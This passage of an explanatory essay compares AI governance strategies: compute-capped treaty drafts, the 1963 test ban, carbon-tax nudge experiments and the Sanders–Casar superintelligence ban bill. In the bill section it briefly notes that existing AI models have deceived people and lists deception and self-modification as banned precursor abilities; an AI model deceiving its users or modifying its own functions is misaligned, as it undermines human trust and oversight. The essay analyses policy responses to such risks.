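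A company might also spread one training run across many small sites. Scher described how slowing the connections between groups of chips might prevent this, since each group could still answer customers' questions but couldn't easily train a model with the others. He was unsure this would work if developers got better at training across distant sites.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online by If Anyone Builds It to accompany a book on the dangers of superintelligence, is meant to close several of these gaps. It has the same main cap as the treaty by Scher and colleagues, 10²⁴ FLOP, but sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model. The head of a new international agency could immediately tighten the limits on training, chip clusters and research if waiting would be dangerous. Each change would lapse after 30 days unless a majority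 of a 15-member council approved it. By comparison, the naval powers took eight years to extend their limits to cruisers. The drawback is that one official could mistakenly shut down a large part of an industry for up to a month.

### The nuclear tests that went underground

By the early 1960s, many people feared fallout from nuclear tests, which had left radioactive strontium in milk and children's teeth. In the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They said in the preamble that they wanted to end all tests permanently, but governments didn't sign a comprehensive ban until September 1996, and it still isn't in force.

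The three countries kept testing underground. Counts differ slightly, but approximate totals are:

| Tests by the three countries | 1945 to August 1963 | After August 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| In the atmosphere, under water or in space | 457 | 0 |
| Underground | 118 | 1,217 |
| Total | 575 | 1,217 |

The Americans and Soviets averaged about 32 tests a year before the treaty and about 42 a year from then until they stopped in the early 1990s. The earlier average is low partly because they paused testing from late 1958 to 1961. The treaty also followed an exceptional peak of about 175 tests in 1962.

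Some of the later testing had been promised to win support for the treaty. The American military chiefs backed it on condition that underground testing continued vigorously, and Kennedy gave the Senate that assurance. Public pressure also fell. The historian Paul Boyer cited polls in which 64 percent of Americans called nuclear war the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 percent did in 1964. The treaty was one likely reason, since it removed the danger of fallout in children's milk. But the Cuban missile crisis had also ended peacefully, and civil rights and Vietnam were taking up more of the public's attention.

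Defenders of the treaty can point to the drop in fallout. UN scientists estimate that the average person's yearly radiation dose from atmospheric tests peaked at about 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 and later fell to about 0.005. The largest source of fallout had stopped, although France and China never joined the treaty and continued atmospheric tests for years.

A full test ban was probably out of reach in 1963 anyway. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to check whether suspicious tremors were earthquakes or tests, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Over the following decades, seismologists became much better at telling the two apart from a distance, which made a full ban easier to verify. Governments could have paid for that research without a partial treaty, but the treaty gave them a written goal to return to. The strongest criticism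 of the treaty is that it set no deadline for reaching that goal and no limit on underground tests in the meantime.

### The carbon-tax experiments

It is hard to tell from history whether a mild measure reduces support for a strong one, because we can't observe how the 1960s would have gone without the test ban. In 2019 the behavioural researchers David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments that tested this directly, mostly with climate policy. The strong measure was a carbon tax of $40 a ton, and the mild one was a "nudge" that would sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out.

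In the first experiment, 201 Americans recruited online imagined that they were policymakers. Half could introduce the tax or do nothing. The other half could introduce the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Support for the tax was 15 percentage points lower in the second group, even though its members could choose both policies.

In later experiments, the researchers changed the wording of the tax, the type of nudge and the order of the choices:

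| Experiment | People compared | Support for tax, alone or first | Support for tax, with nudge available or first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat with the same wording | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat stressing the tax's costs | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Green energy nudge | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Retirement savings nudge | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| Tax or nudge decided first | 409 | 61% | 43% |
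| Same, with graduates of a public policy school | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| Same, in the final experiment | 379 | 70% | 60% |

Across the climate experiments, the average effect was 0.30 standard deviations, which is fairly small by the usual conventions but large enough to change the result of a close vote. Taken alone, the drops in the two repeats and the final experiment could each have been due to chance. Support for the carbon tax fell only when the alternative addressed the same problem. The retirement nudge made no difference to it, so people weren't simply reluctant to choose two policies.

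The final experiment also tested two remedies. Some people learned before choosing that the nudge would do little to reduce total emissions, and 72 percent of them supported the tax. Others learned that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes, and 73 percent supported it. Both figures are slightly higher than the 70 percent support among people who considered the tax first. Support for the nudge stayed at around 80 percent throughout.

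The surveys were short and the choices hypothetical, and the researchers say they can't tell how much the effect would apply to real legislation. If something similar happens with AI, a government announcing a chip registry could counter it simply by saying that the registry doesn't stop anyone from training a more dangerous model. Politicians may find this hard, because they would have to resist overselling their achievement.

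Asking about the nudge first lowered support for the tax, but asking about the tax first didn't lower support for the nudge. That gives campaigners for a strong measure some reason to ask for it first.

### The Casar–Sanders bill

Senator Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September 2026, and Representative Casar introduced the House bill a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Their first summary defined superintelligence to include AI that could "match or exceed" human abilities. The later definition, in the press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, is narrower. It requires AI to exceed human performance across most domains, or to be capable of destroying humanity or taking away its power.

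The bill would also ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. This part could matter much sooner than the main ban, since existing models have deceived people.

Developers would have to pause work on any model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold each year. Developers couldn't train, modify or fine-tune such models, or release ones they had withheld. This closes one gap in a simple training cap, although a company might need to modify a model to repair a fault. After the pause, companies would submit plans before developing an advanced model and get approval before deploying it. According to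 Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could also order a dangerous system off the internet or have it disabled.

The bill would create much of the system that supporters of gradual steps want, but companies would have to stop while the government built it.

The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had made its rules, so its length would depend heavily on the president, who would nominate the department's head. A president who opposed the pause could fill the posts quickly and approve weak rules, while one who supported it could leave posts empty for years. Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models, according to The Standard, so his appointees would be unlikely to write strict rules.

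In September, the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gave the bill "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats have since won both houses, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, wants a pause and a ban at the top of their agenda from the first day. But unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. They would also need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

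### The case for banning first

The treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website considers having governments take smaller steps that only keep open the option of shutting down AI research. It doesn't recommend this approach, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. On this view, a government that waits for better evidence could get it too late to act on it.

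Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver knows the edge is getting closer but not where it is, so the sensible choice is to brake early. Sanders uses a similar image. The argument is good if the edge is close and the fog won't lift. But if researchers can learn to see warning signs in time, slowing down while they look may be enough, and stopping early would have a real downside.

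Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued in a 30 November essay, reported by Common Dreams, that regulating models one by one would fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They warned that Amodei's proposed law could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This is the substitution problem from the carbon-tax experiments, with the added danger that the mild measure gives official approval to the development it was meant to restrain.

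A mild law can also replace stronger ones. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI said that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. By his account, it would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. If Congress passed such a law, states could no longer enforce the stronger laws it overrode, even if public opinion had not changed. Supporters of an interim federal law can avoid this by making it a minimum that states may exceed, which Amodei says he largely favours.

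### The case for building the machinery first

Supporters of staged steps reply that nobody can enforce a ban without inspectors, chip records and a way to tell what chips are doing. Even Scher, one of the ban's own advocates, says verifying chip use is still early-stage research and calls the ban on AI research one of the weak points in MIRI's plan. Chips that report their own activity might work well one day, but a government could tamper with today's chips if it owned them.

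The notes to the treaty in If Anyone Builds It also mention that the International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that treaty's negotiators could assign inspections of nuclear sites to an existing agency. An AI treaty would have to create its own agency, and If Anyone Builds It gives members only 120 days to find all their large chip clusters and move them into monitored facilities. The Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of a ban without inspectors, because the Soviet Union secretly broke it.

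Others accept the danger but object to a ban by one country. Casar told reporters that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, though his bill would take effect without one. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported. He had already called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and Xi.

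In a clip on Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar cites the Cold War as a model for international agreements and says there is still time to act. The superpowers' nuclear agreements do show that bitter rivals can agree on limits, but the Partial Test Ban and SALT I were the sort of partial measures that his bill is meant to go beyond.

The two sides' main assumptions fit into a short calculation. The chance that a ban works is roughly

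chance it passes × chance governments can enforce it

Suppose a ban has a 10 percent chance of passing now and, without enforcement machinery, a 30 percent chance of being enforceable. The chance of getting an enforceable ban is then 3 percent. Now suppose governments build the machinery first. This doubles the chance that the ban is enforceable to 60 percent but cuts its chance of passing by a fifth (about the proportional drop in the first carbon-tax experiment), to 8 percent. The chance of getting an enforceable ban is now 8 percent × 60 percent, or 4.8 percent, so building first looks better.

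But building takes time, and the advantage disappears if there is more than a 37.5 percent chance that someone creates superintelligence before the ban arrives. With the larger drop in the green energy experiment, from 45 to 26 percent, it disappears at about 14 percent. Survey support is a poor substitute for votes in Congress, and all the other numbers are invented. Still, the calculation shows why people who expect superintelligence soon tend to distrust gradual steps, even if they agree that enforcement needs machinery.

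### Evidence that would favour each side

Some of these assumptions are testable before anyone has to choose between the two approaches:

| What to look for | Would favour banning first | Would favour building first |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys that offer a halt with and without a mild AI rule | Support for a halt drops even after people learn how little the rule does | Support holds once they know |
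| Votes after a mild law passes | Legislators cite it as a reason to reject stronger limits | Many of the same legislators vote for stronger limits |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Developers keep finding these abilities only after training | Tests give months of warning |
| Trial inspections | Existing methods find nearly all large clusters within weeks | Inspectors miss many clusters without years of records |

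The surveys would be quick and cheap. Researchers could copy the carbon-tax design almost exactly, replacing the tax with a halt on frontier AI and the nudge with a chip registry. They could also test the incident channel, which affects companies less and might be easier to mistake for a solution.

The warning signs so far slightly favour banning first. OpenAI had already built Astra when it warned that the model might be rated Critical, but it had not yet released it. A dangerous ability that emerged during training and went unnoticed would be much stronger evidence for banning first.

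The votes will take longer, but Bullock has proposed a way to learn something before then. He wants someone to write the strong federal bill that Amodei's essay describes, so that Anthropic has to say publicly whether it supports the bill. Bullock predicts the company will oppose strong laws in practice, but says he would love to be wrong.
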